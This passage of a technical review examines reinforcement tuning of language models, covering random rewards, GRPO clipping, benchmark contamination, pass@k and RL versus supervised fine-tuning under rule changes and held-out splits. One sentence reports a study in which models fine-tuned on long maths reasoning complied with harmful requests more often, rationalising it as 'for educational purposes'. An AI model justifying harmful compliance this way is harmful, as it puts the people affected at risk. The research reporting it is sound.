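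The contrast between old and new tests supports recall as an explanation. However, 109 of the 128 newly correct answers survived the intervention. Yan and colleagues think this is because the memorised material is spread over more of the network, but it could also be because the gain had little to do with memory. They also treat another test, Minerva, as contaminated because scores rose sharply on it. A sharp rise isn't evidence of contamination on its own, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed only 0.4% of Minerva problems in Wu and colleagues' 60% test.

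Newer models may have the same problem. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B could complete truncated test problems much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did.

### How clipping could turn noise into a push

Random rewards might strengthen the effects of contamination or the use of code, but neither explains why rewards given at random would strengthen anything. Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening to GRPO's clip, which they set at 20% in either direction. They used each batch of answers for eight successive updates, so probabilities could drift from their recorded values during those updates.

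Let R be a token's current probability divided by its recorded one. Averaged over the coin tosses, the push on that token is:

- upward if R is below 0.8
- zero if R is between 0.8 and 1.2
- downward if R is above 1.2

When the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above 1.2, clipping removes the effect of positive advantages but not negative ones, so the average push is downward. Below 0.8, it removes the effect of negative advantages but not positive ones, so the average push is upward. Clipping therefore tends to move a token's probability back toward its old value when it has drifted too far.

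This pull favours tokens that were already likely. For a token with a recorded probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so this token never gets the downward push, but it gets an upward one if its probability falls below 0.68. A token recorded at 0.02 gets the downward push as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Over many updates, the model increasingly favours its most common behaviours, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B include writing code. Wu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to memorised answers, whose tokens also start with high probabilities.

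When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model. They disabled it in three ways. Removing it from the code made training erratic, and some runs still improved a lot. The other two methods changed the batch sizes, which also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so the lack of improvement may have been due to fewer updates.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and similar settings and got the opposite result. Runs without the clip often improved, while some runs with it got worse. The clip was active on at most 0.2% of tokens, and the paper calculated that the ordinary random push was at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction.

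That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because random pushes tend to cancel out. Over n updates, random pushes of size 17 add up to about 17√n, while a consistent push of size 1 adds up to n. The consistent push overtakes the random ones after 289 updates, and the runs by Shao and colleagues made about 2,400. The unclipped runs that improved are harder to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' explanation. Clipping may contribute to the gain, but it does not seem to be necessary.

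Research on faulty graders suggests that random rewards should usually teach nothing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe a theory in which the speed of learning is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers refused)

When a fair coin decides the rewards, half the wrong answers are rewarded and half the right ones are not, so J is 0 and the theory predicts that the model will drift in no particular direction. In one cited study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. With the rewards reversed for half the questions, it learned nothing. The gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B under random rewards are therefore an exception that depends on the model.

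### Ability that training had not yet brought out

Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their answers are already right, leaving few wrong ones to reward by accident. If c of 16 answers are correct, the credit that random rewards divert from the correct ones is, on average, c(16 − c)/16. This is 4 when half the answers are right and 0.94 when 15 are. The formula helps to explain why random rewards harm a strong model less, but not why they improve it.

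In support, the team obtained gains from a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and concluded that contamination could not explain them. But they also write that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so this model is a poor test of that conclusion.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided memorised questions by generating new arithmetic word problems. They applied reinforcement tuning to checkpoints that the OLMo developers had saved during the original training of OLMo-2-7B, using correct rewards in some runs and coin tosses in others. These are the average gains at three checkpoints:

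| Checkpoint | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Early mid-training (5 billion tokens more) | Large gains | +26.8 |

Mid-training is a later stage of pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of texts. Mao and colleagues call the three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). In their view, a model first acquires the relevant knowledge, then becomes able to use it when rewarded for right answers, and finally needs only a prompt and some practice to use it.

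To test Chen and colleagues' explanation, the team trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs each, the later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 points with one set of answers and 13.7 with the other, compared with 0.6 and 2.9 for the earlier checkpoint. Both received the same number of accidental rewards for wrong answers, so the difference must have come from the models themselves.

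In another experiment, they replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so it must have had most of the necessary ability already. Training may only have made it finish its answers in the requested form, and the researchers accept that the mechanism could be that superficial.

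Random rewards were also very unreliable. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and scores rose by more than 10 points on average at only three. At the checkpoint with the 26.8-point average gain, most of the gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

Even so, the experiments show that random rewards can help a model outside the Qwen family on questions it has not seen. Contamination may account for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it cannot be the general explanation. The idea that training brings out dormant abilities fits the widest range of results, partly because it is the least specific explanation and gives little basis for predicting which abilities will emerge, or in which runs.

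### Does tuning add ability or make existing answers likelier?

If random rewards can improve a model this much, correct rewards may also do little more than make it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the pass@k scores of tuned models with those of their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

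The tuned models scored higher when each model had one attempt. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its tuned version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero and DAPO, began nearly 30 points ahead of their starting models but eventually fell behind.

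With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the starting model had solved 25 questions on which its average accuracy was below 5%. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning. The same was true for 23 of the tuned model's 25 questions. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

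Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement tuning methods of the time made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions could extend that range. They left open the possibility that reinforcement tuning could extend it too, and suggested training at larger scale and training over many steps in an interactive environment.

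Wu and colleagues tested models on generated arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned a higher reward than the best of its 16 answers before training. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did not. Wu and colleagues think that Qwen learned to combine single steps it could already do into longer calculations.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. A model that gets each step right half the time, independently, completes a ten-step problem on average once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it completes the problem 60% of the time. With 16 attempts, the untuned model has a 1.6% chance of at least one success, so the tuned model seems to have gained a new ability. With 1,024 attempts, the untuned model's chance is 63%, so it seems to have had the ability already. Wu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't refute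 that of Yue and colleagues, who allowed far more attempts, but it does show that whether training seems to add an ability depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. Whether or not the ability is new, the training helps someone who can make only a few attempts.

Some work from 2026 suggests that the training method matters too. Cue-GRPO's lead over ordinary GRPO at 256 attempts is a sign that some of the narrowing may come from how GRPO distributes credit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues for curriculum training, which orders problems by difficulty. Practice on easier problems may help a model get its first correct answers to questions on which every sampled answer used to fail.

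Mao and colleagues' results don't settle the dispute, because they left measuring pass@k for future work. The untuned checkpoint might have found many of the same answers in a few hundred attempts, so the rise of 79.5 points from 2.5% may not reflect a new ability.

### What each control rules out

If a random reward raises scores as much as a real one, the gain did not depend on knowing which answers were right. If it produces no gain, the information in the real reward mattered, but that information may have taught the model to box its answers rather than to reason better. Training with a reward for format alone helps to distinguish these two explanations. The random-reward test also needs several runs, because single runs in Mao and colleagues' experiments ranged from a collapse to a gain of 60 points. They point out that a random reward excludes information about correctness only if nobody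 uses test scores to decide when to stop training or which run to keep.

Testing a second model family helps avoid mistaking a peculiarity of one model for a property of the training method. The test is less useful if both families were trained on the same test questions, or if one was trained on the outputs of a model that had been. A failure to reproduce a result in the second family is also hard to interpret. For example, Shao and colleagues found little benefit from random rewards for OLMo 2, while Mao and colleagues found large gains at some of its checkpoints on a different task.

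A model cannot have memorised the exact questions in a benchmark newer than itself. It may still have learned the question type and the expected answer format, so a gain on new questions can come from habits like writing code or finishing an answer properly.

Shao and colleagues tested models trained with placebo rewards, such as random ones, on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended. On the 2024 exam, random rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 exam, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The exam has only 30 questions, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

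## Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning when the rules change

Training with a random reward shows whether a gain depends on rewarding correct answers. Even if it does, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers might have produced the same gain. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing, and concluded that reinforcement learning generalized to the new rules while SFT did not. Later studies reproduced SFT's failure but traced much of it to the training examples.

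### Two tasks, each with two sets of rules

In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The test prompt states the new rule, and every test hand contains at least one of these cards. For example, with a king, a six and two fours, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 makes 24 under the training rule. Under the test rule that sum is 27, so the model needs another formula, such as 4 × (13 − 6) − 4.

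In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets, choosing one action at a time. During training it names its turns by compass direction, such as north or east, but in the test it must use relative directions, such as left or slightly right. A typical instruction is "turn left to face east", which contains the correct word under either rule.

Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), spending equal compute on each. The RL algorithm was PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Each task had a text version and a version with images. These are the scores under the changed rules, in per cent:

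| Task | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL improved all four scores and SFT lowered all four, but in the text versions of the tasks, RL helped much more in navigation than in the card game. In navigation, it added 11.0 points and removed 57% of the starting checkpoint's errors. In the card game, it added 3.5 points and removed 4% of the errors, so the tuned model still failed on 85% of hands. One reason may be that the navigation test only changes which word the model must pick, while the card test also requires arithmetic with numbers absent from training.

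The two tasks are also scored differently. A hand counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, with feedback from a checking program after each failure. The navigation score is the share of individual steps that are correct. If a route has ten steps and errors are independent, 80.8% accuracy per step means completing 12% of routes, and 91.8% means completing 43%. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

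The card result depends on how many attempts the model gets. In a separate experiment on the text game, RL raised the score under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten attempts per hand and by 0.5 points with one. Much of what the model learned from RL may therefore have been how to use the checker's comments. The main SFT examples contained no failed attempts or comments, but a model trained in a further SFT run that included them still got worse under the new rule.

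SFT's score of 1.3% in text navigation probably overstates the damage. A route ends after two wrong answers at the same point, and the example routes in the paper start with a turn. A model that keeps writing "east" may fail at that turn and never reach the steps where it only has to move forward, which has the same name under both rules.

The team also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. RL on black suits raised the score on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. RL on New York streets raised the share of routes completed in a nine-city test from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, so the scores correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes. RL's gain of 11 routes is too large to be chance, but SFT's loss of one route could be.

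### One rule repeated in every example

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, proposed that the collapse occurred because every SFT example stated the same rule, so the model learned to ignore the sentence stating it. They tested this on the text card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. After SFT, Qwen solved 98% of the Sokoban puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the four moves, for instance as the numbers 1 to 4.

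The team then built a "fake" test, which gives the new names but counts only answers in the old ones as correct. Qwen scored 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was answering in the old vocabulary. Llama behaved the same way in the card game, scoring 71% under the training rule, 0% under new rules and 68% on the fake test. Qwen did not show this pattern in the card game, where it scored 61% under the training rule but only 1% on the fake test.

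If a fixed rule causes the problem, varying it should help. Lin and colleagues gave the face cards different values across the training examples, always stating them in the prompt. They also tried adding written reasoning to the examples, which otherwise contained only the answer. These are the success rates in the card game, in per cent, when the face cards counted as 5 and when they followed Chu and colleagues' 11, 12, 13 rule:

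| Training | Qwen, all 5 | Qwen, 11–13 | Llama, all 5 | Llama, 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only, one rule | 23 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 71 | 7 | 64 | 6 |
| SFT, reasoning, one rule | 90 | 86 | 91 | 86 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied rules | 93 | 89 | 93 | 89 |
| RL | 80 | 80 | 87 | 76 |

Varying the rule largely fixed the easier shift but hardly helped with the one Chu and colleagues had used, which introduces unfamiliar numbers. SFT models handled that shift only after training on written reasoning. In Sokoban, varied names mattered more than written reasoning. On the hardest renaming, Qwen scored 22% after training on reasoning with fixed names and 84% after training on answers alone with varied names. The fixed prompt therefore explains why SFT models ignored new vocabulary, but much of the original card-game failure had a different cause.

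Two features of the experiment favour SFT. The SFT models were trained on reasoning from a version of Qwen3-8B that the team had already improved by RL on the same tasks. For each method, the team also reported the checkpoint with the best average across the tests, including the shifted ones, so those tests were not held out. The RL comparator was also weak in places. Llama reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban after RL, compared with about 92% after the plainest SFT. RL's one clear lead was on five-card hands, where Llama scored 37% after RL and 23% after the best combination of SFT data.

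### How long, on what data and with which model

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026) examines the same question under a wider shift, in which models are trained on maths and tested on coding, science and following instructions. It varies the length of training, the data and the model.

The length of training can reverse the conclusion. These are scores for Qwen3-14B, in per cent, as SFT on 20,000 long maths solutions progressed:

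| Stage of training | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| After 20 updates | 14.8 | 36.1 |
| After one pass through the data | 43.3 | 59.6 |
| After eight passes | 55.1 | 68.9 |

Researchers who stopped after one pass would conclude that SFT had lowered the model's instruction-following score by 4.6 points, but after eight passes they would find a gain of 4.7. At the low point, the model's answers to one multiple-choice test averaged about 27,000 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many were probably cut off before reaching a conclusion.

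To test the effect of the training data, the researchers kept the maths questions but replaced the long solutions written by a larger model with short, human-written ones of mixed quality. The coding score fell to 20.4%, far below its starting level. Training on long solutions to the number game Countdown raised it to 43.8%, even though the game involves no programming. The researchers suggest that the model had picked up general habits such as checking its work and backtracking.

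Transfer also depended on the model. Trained on the same long maths solutions, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.9 points in coding, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained or lost only slightly on every test. Training on long maths reasoning also made models comply with harmful requests more often. Their reasoning often justified complying, for example by treating the request as "for educational purposes".

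The paper also compares SFT with GRPO, using the same starting model, questions, batch size, answer limit and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, though results on general abilities were mixed. But SFT trained on solutions from a model more than twice as large, and the comparison did not control for total compute. The results show that SFT with a good teacher can beat a particular GRPO run, but they do not establish that SFT generalises better.

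### Matching the number of answers

Hou and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied how many answers SFT received. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B on maths, with RL sampling eight answers per question, and tested it on twelve tasks outside maths. They built the SFT datasets to match the RL run in four ways:

| What SFT matched | Number of SFT examples |
|---|---|
| The questions, with one correct answer each | about 15,000 |
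| The questions RL had solved at least once, with one correct answer each | about 10,000 |
| The number of correct answers in RL | about 39,000 |
| The number of all answers in RL, right or wrong | about 138,000 |

The untuned model averaged 33.8 on the twelve tasks, and RL raised this to 43.8. SFT on answers from the RL-tuned model reached 38.7 when matched by question and 43.7 when matched by all answers. SFT therefore roughly equalled RL on this measure once it had as many examples.

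SFT on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-tuned model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B scored 44.4, which is 0.6 higher than RL. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.6 if the two errors are independent, and it is no evidence that SFT is better than RL. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not repeat the training with other seeds.

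SFT's results depended heavily on the source of the answers. When all 138,000 came from Qwen3-14B, SFT averaged only 36.7. SFT therefore matched RL here by training on the RL-tuned model's answers, which isn't an option for a developer who wants to avoid running RL. With Qwen3-8B-Base as the starting model, the pattern was similar but weaker: 42.5 for RL, 42.1 for SFT on the RL-tuned model's answers and 39.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's.

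About 98,600 of the 138,000 examples had wrong final answers, and SFT trained the model to imitate these along with the correct ones. The wrong answers did surprisingly little harm. Replacing about 10,000 of them with correct ones left the average at 43.4, and two language models judged most of the intermediate steps in a sample to be sound.

The extra compute cannot explain the benefit of more examples, because repeating a smaller dataset with about the same compute gave lower scores. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found the opposite, with eight passes over 2,500 examples beating one pass over 20,000. Its additional examples were new questions with very long solutions, while Hou and colleagues added more answers to the same questions. Neither result gives a general rule about repetition.

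### A score of 1.1 on a test with ten options

In Hou and colleagues' detailed table for the comparison matched by question, the SFT model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, against 9.2 for the untuned model and 45.7 for the RL model. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, so guessing should earn about 10%. The strangely low 1.1 suggests that the grader could not read many of the SFT model's choices. The same SFT model scored 75.0 on MATH-500, level with the RL model's 74.8, so it had not lost the ability to reason.

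Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5 gives the untuned 7B model a score of 45.0 on MMLU-Pro when the prompt includes worked examples, almost the same as the RL model's 45.7. On this test, RL may have done little more than get the model to state its choice in a form the grader accepts, which also inflated some of the maths gains. The reported scores also conflict on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Hou and colleagues report 10.9 before tuning and 42.9 after RL, while Alibaba reports 70.4 for the untuned model, again with worked examples.

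MMLU-Pro, its variant MMLU-Pro+, BIG-Bench Hard and the planning test ACPBench account for 88% of RL's average gain across the twelve tasks. The average gain on the other eight is 1.7 points. The evaluation software normally scores several of those eight, including ARC and PIQA, by checking which listed option the model gives the highest probability, so the model never has to write an answer that a program can read. RL lowered the ARC score by 0.1 and the PIQA score by 1.0. However, this scoring also prevents the model from reasoning in writing, so a real improvement could go undetected.

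Removing the two MMLU tests from the averages shows how much they affect the comparison between RL and SFT:

| Model | All twelve tasks | Without the two MMLU tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |

When two tests are excluded, RL's lead shrinks from about 5 points to 1.6 over one SFT model and from about 9 to 3.0 over the other. The grader seems to have been unable to read the SFT models' answers on those two tests, which therefore account for most of SFT's apparent failure to generalise.

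The share of RL's own gain that is due to format is harder to estimate. Replacing only the untuned model's MMLU-Pro score with the published one removes about 30% of the average gain. If format explained the gains on all four large contributors, the share would be 88%. The published scores come from different prompts, so even the lower figure is rough. Format could also explain part of the improvement from 38.7 to 43.7 with more SFT examples, if the larger dataset taught the model to present its choice more clearly. Rescoring the saved answers with a more flexible extractor, as Lyu did for other models, would narrow the range with little extra work.

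### What a fair comparison has to match

Equalising one resource usually makes another unequal, so no single comparison is fair for every purpose. Researchers should choose which resource to equalise based on what they want to know.

| Held equal | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Questions | Which method gets more out of a limited set of problems? |
| Correct answers | Does RL gain anything from its failed attempts or from the way it learns? |
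| All answers | Does the way of learning matter once both methods train on as many examples? |
| Total compute | Which method is the better use of a fixed budget? |
| Tuning effort | Is one method better, or did one team search harder for good settings? |
| Rule for choosing checkpoints | Which method would give a developer the better model to release? |

Chu and colleagues compare RL and SFT at equal compute, counting 6 operations per model parameter for each token of training and 2 for each token the model generates. They estimate that RL in the card game generates six tokens for every token it trains on, so each training token takes 6 + 2 × 6 = 18 operations per parameter, compared with 6 in SFT. With equal compute, SFT trains on three times as many tokens. Matching compute is the right comparison for someone with a fixed budget, but here all the extra tokens came from examples with the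 same rule, which gave SFT more opportunity to overfit to it.

Hou and colleagues equalised the compute used to train on the answers but not the compute used to produce them. Their best SFT runs required a finished RL run and then another round of sampling from the tuned model. A developer who already has the RL-tuned model can ignore the compute for the RL run. Otherwise, RL followed by SFT must use more compute than RL alone.

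Papers often report only the settings that worked, so unequal tuning effort is easy to overlook. It is unlikely to explain RL's lead in Chu and colleagues' card game with images. SFT did badly there even under the training rule, and none of the ten additional SFT configurations they tried got much beyond 30%. They tried only two learning rates for RL.

Evaluators should choose checkpoints without using the shifted test, either by fixing the training budget or by taking the best score on held-out questions of the training type. Choosing the checkpoint with the best shifted-test score for each method treats the methods equally, but it shows what each could achieve if the developer already knew the test. Stopping both after the same number of updates can bias the comparison against SFT, because a model fine-tuned on long solutions may still be in its early performance dip.

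The starting checkpoint can also change the result. Chu and colleagues found that RL failed to improve Llama without prior SFT, and that it could not correct a checkpoint that SFT had badly overfitted to the training rule. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) compared two models given the same number of SFT examples and then the same RL. One was fine-tuned on solutions that reached the answer in varied ways, the other on solutions that were similar to each other. The model trained on varied solutions had a pass@8 16.9 points higher on puzzle types that appeared in RL but not in SFT. Each result came from a single run, but the gap is larger than many published differences between SFT and RL.

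Their explanation uses the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the sampled answers get the same reward. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight answers per question, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 99% when the probability of a correct answer, p, is 0.5, and 34% when p is 0.05. A model that solves every question half the time therefore gives GRPO a useful signal on almost every question, while a model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest gives it none, although both have an average accuracy of 50%. When Zhang and colleagues measured this on 64 maths questions before RL, the model with varied examples had mixed results on 54.7% of them and the other on 46.9%. The difference is only five questions,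 which is weak support for the explanation.

### The best remaining case for reinforcement learning

The evidence does not support the claim that SFT inherently memorises. With varied prompts and written reasoning, SFT passed the same rule change it had originally failed. However, its best results in two of these studies relied on examples written by an RL-tuned model. When Hou and colleagues instead used examples from a stronger model that had not been RL-tuned on their questions, SFT did worse than RL for both starting models, even with the number of answers matched. The faulty MMLU-Pro scoring may explain some of that gap.

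RL's advantage may therefore come from the examples it generates. The model practises on its own answers, which suit what it can already do, and tries many approaches to each question. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the solution methods in each dataset, and found 138 in total. The answers sampled during RL covered 137 of them. A dataset with one answer per question from the finished RL model covered 101, and a dataset with eight answers per question covered 132. They also prove, for a very simplified one-layer model, that RL learns all the valid methods equally, while SFT neglects those that are rare in its examples. Real models are far more complicated, but the proof fits the finding that SFT caught up as its dataset grew.

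RL may also do less damage to existing abilities. According to Lin and colleagues, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that SFT makes a model forget more than RL does, because RL keeps it closer to its starting point. This could matter most in Chu and colleagues' setup, where a developer has a checking program but only bare answers under a single rule to train on. Starting from the same checkpoint, the model could still follow a new rule after RL but not after further SFT.

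## Holding out questions, task families, graders and checkpoints

Most papers on reinforcement tuning train on one part of a benchmark and test on different questions from it, which is a milder test than changing a rule. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether keeping the test questions out of training still affects the score.

### Training on the test questions

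The team tuned Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on a benchmark's training questions. They then tuned fresh copies of the same models on the test questions themselves, and gave both versions the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is the lead of the model that practised on the test (the "oracle") as a share of its score:

gap = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent. Here, DeepScaler means a collection of about 40,000 maths problems, not the model with a similar name. HeadQA consists of questions from Spanish medical exams.

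| Benchmark | Untuned | Tuned on a tenth of the training questions | Tuned on all training questions | Tuned on the test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53 |

Held-out questions are meant to detect a model that has learned only its training questions. Such a model should score well below the oracle, which is trained on the test questions, and a model that generalises better should score closer to it. In these results, ordinary training already produces almost the same score as the oracle, so a method that generalises better could raise the score very little. The gap was also no more than 1.1% with the DAPO algorithm, with Llama-3-8B and on three benchmarks outside mathematics.

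A model with a gap near zero may have generalised completely to new questions from the same source, which is a real but limited achievement. The oracle is also a weaker ceiling than its name suggests, since it still failed a quarter of the MATH questions it had trained on. A model trained with GRPO cannot simply memorise the hardest answers, because it learns nothing from questions it always fails.

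Longer training on fewer questions can open a gap between a model's scores on those questions and on others. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 programming problems until it solved 80% of them, up from 26%. Its score on unrelated problems rose only from 22% to 37%. The Oracle Performance Gap therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the benchmark.

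On MATH and HeadQA, training on a tenth of the questions produced about 90% of the gain from training on all of them. With so few questions, tuning probably brought out an existing ability or taught an answer format, rather than teaching mathematics or medicine. On HeadQA, the untuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.2%, lower than the untuned 3-billion-parameter model's 55.0%, which suggests that the larger model was losing points for the format of its answers.

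Chen and colleagues contrast these results with SFT on worked solutions, where the gap ranged from 4.7% to 36.0%. Two sets of scores make this contrast less clear. On MATH, SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 68.8% to 42.0% when it used the training questions, and to 64.2% when it used the test questions. The HeadQA scores reported for SFT on the test questions match the untuned models' scores to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

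### Distant, harder and counterfactual questions

Since ordinary test questions could not separate the models, Chen and colleagues built three more demanding tests. For the first, they turned about 45,000 problems into numerical representations of their meaning and trained on 2,000 that lay close together. They then tested the tuned models on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training set. These are the gains over the untuned models, in points:

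| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models is more convincing than the losses at the greatest distance, which amount to two or three questions out of 80. The distant problems may have been harder or of a different type, so distance may not have caused the decline.

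For the difficulty test, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the questions into five levels. The team trained a separate model on each level and tested it on the training questions from all five. The 7-billion-parameter models had similar averages, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the model trained on that level scored 64.0%, while the model trained on the easiest level scored 52.0%, the same as the untuned model. Chen and colleagues conclude that an average can hide large differences in ability.

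Much of that 12-point lead came from testing a model on its own training questions. On new questions of the hardest level, the same comparison gave 52.5% against 50.0%. Those scores move in steps of 2.5 points, so the lead was one question out of about 40. The 3-billion-parameter models differed more on new questions, 47.5% against 32.5%, but the team had chosen each model's checkpoint by its score on that same test.

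For the counterfactual test, Gemini rewrote maths problems so that each included a false rule for the model to follow. In one problem, addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division, and the model had to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under that rule the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the answer is 3, but the model used the normal order and answered 1. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on counterfactual ones, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 95% solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop.

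These scores show that the tuned models often applied a familiar rule instead of the stated one. Without scores for the untuned models, we can't tell whether reinforcement tuning caused this. If an untuned model had scored 30% on the counterfactual problems, tuning would have helped it follow false rules.

### What each kind of split supports

A test can differ from training in several ways, and each supports a different claim. The table lists them roughly from the smallest change to the largest, though a much harder question can be a bigger change than a small change of rule.

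| What training leaves out | What a gain on the test supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | The model does better on more questions from this source | Whether it would do so on questions from anywhere else |
| The wording | The gain does not depend on the original phrasing | Whether the model can solve different problems |
| Harder questions | The skill extends past the difficulty it practised | Whether it extends to other subjects |
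| Rules | The model can apply a rule it did not practise | Whether it can do a different kind of task |
| Whole task families | Training improved something that different tasks share | Which shared skill improved |

*ProRetrieval* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) held out individual questions. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to turn requests into search programs, and reinforcement learning added 12.9 percentage points to what supervised fine-tuning had achieved. A single automated generator wrote both the training and test requests. It chose a logical structure at random, filled it with details from a document and had GPT-4o phrase the result as a request. In the shopping version, the 20,000 training requests and 3,000 test requests all concerned the same 3,000 products. The gain therefore supports a claim about new requests from this generator, but real shoppers may be vaguer, make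 mistakes or ask for combinations the generator never produces.

*The Generalization Spectrum* separates several kinds of change by building tests around each training problem. Its researchers compared RL and SFT checkpoints that solved about the same share of the training problems, so that neither method could lead elsewhere just by having learned those problems better. These are the scores with that share at about 70%:

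| Test | Untuned | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problems, in Python | 26 | 71 | 69 |
| The same problems, in C++ | 24 | 63 | 44 |
| The same problems, retold with a new story | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| Different problems from the same algorithm family | 24 | 32 | 18 |
| Unrelated problems | 22 | 34 | 20 |

RL did better than SFT on every new test, but its 14-point gain on the retold problems is hardly larger than its 12-point gain on unrelated ones. Most of what the model had learned about particular problems did not help once the story changed, even though the same program would still have solved them. Without the unrelated problems for comparison, the 14-point gain might have been mistaken for evidence that the model understood the underlying problems.

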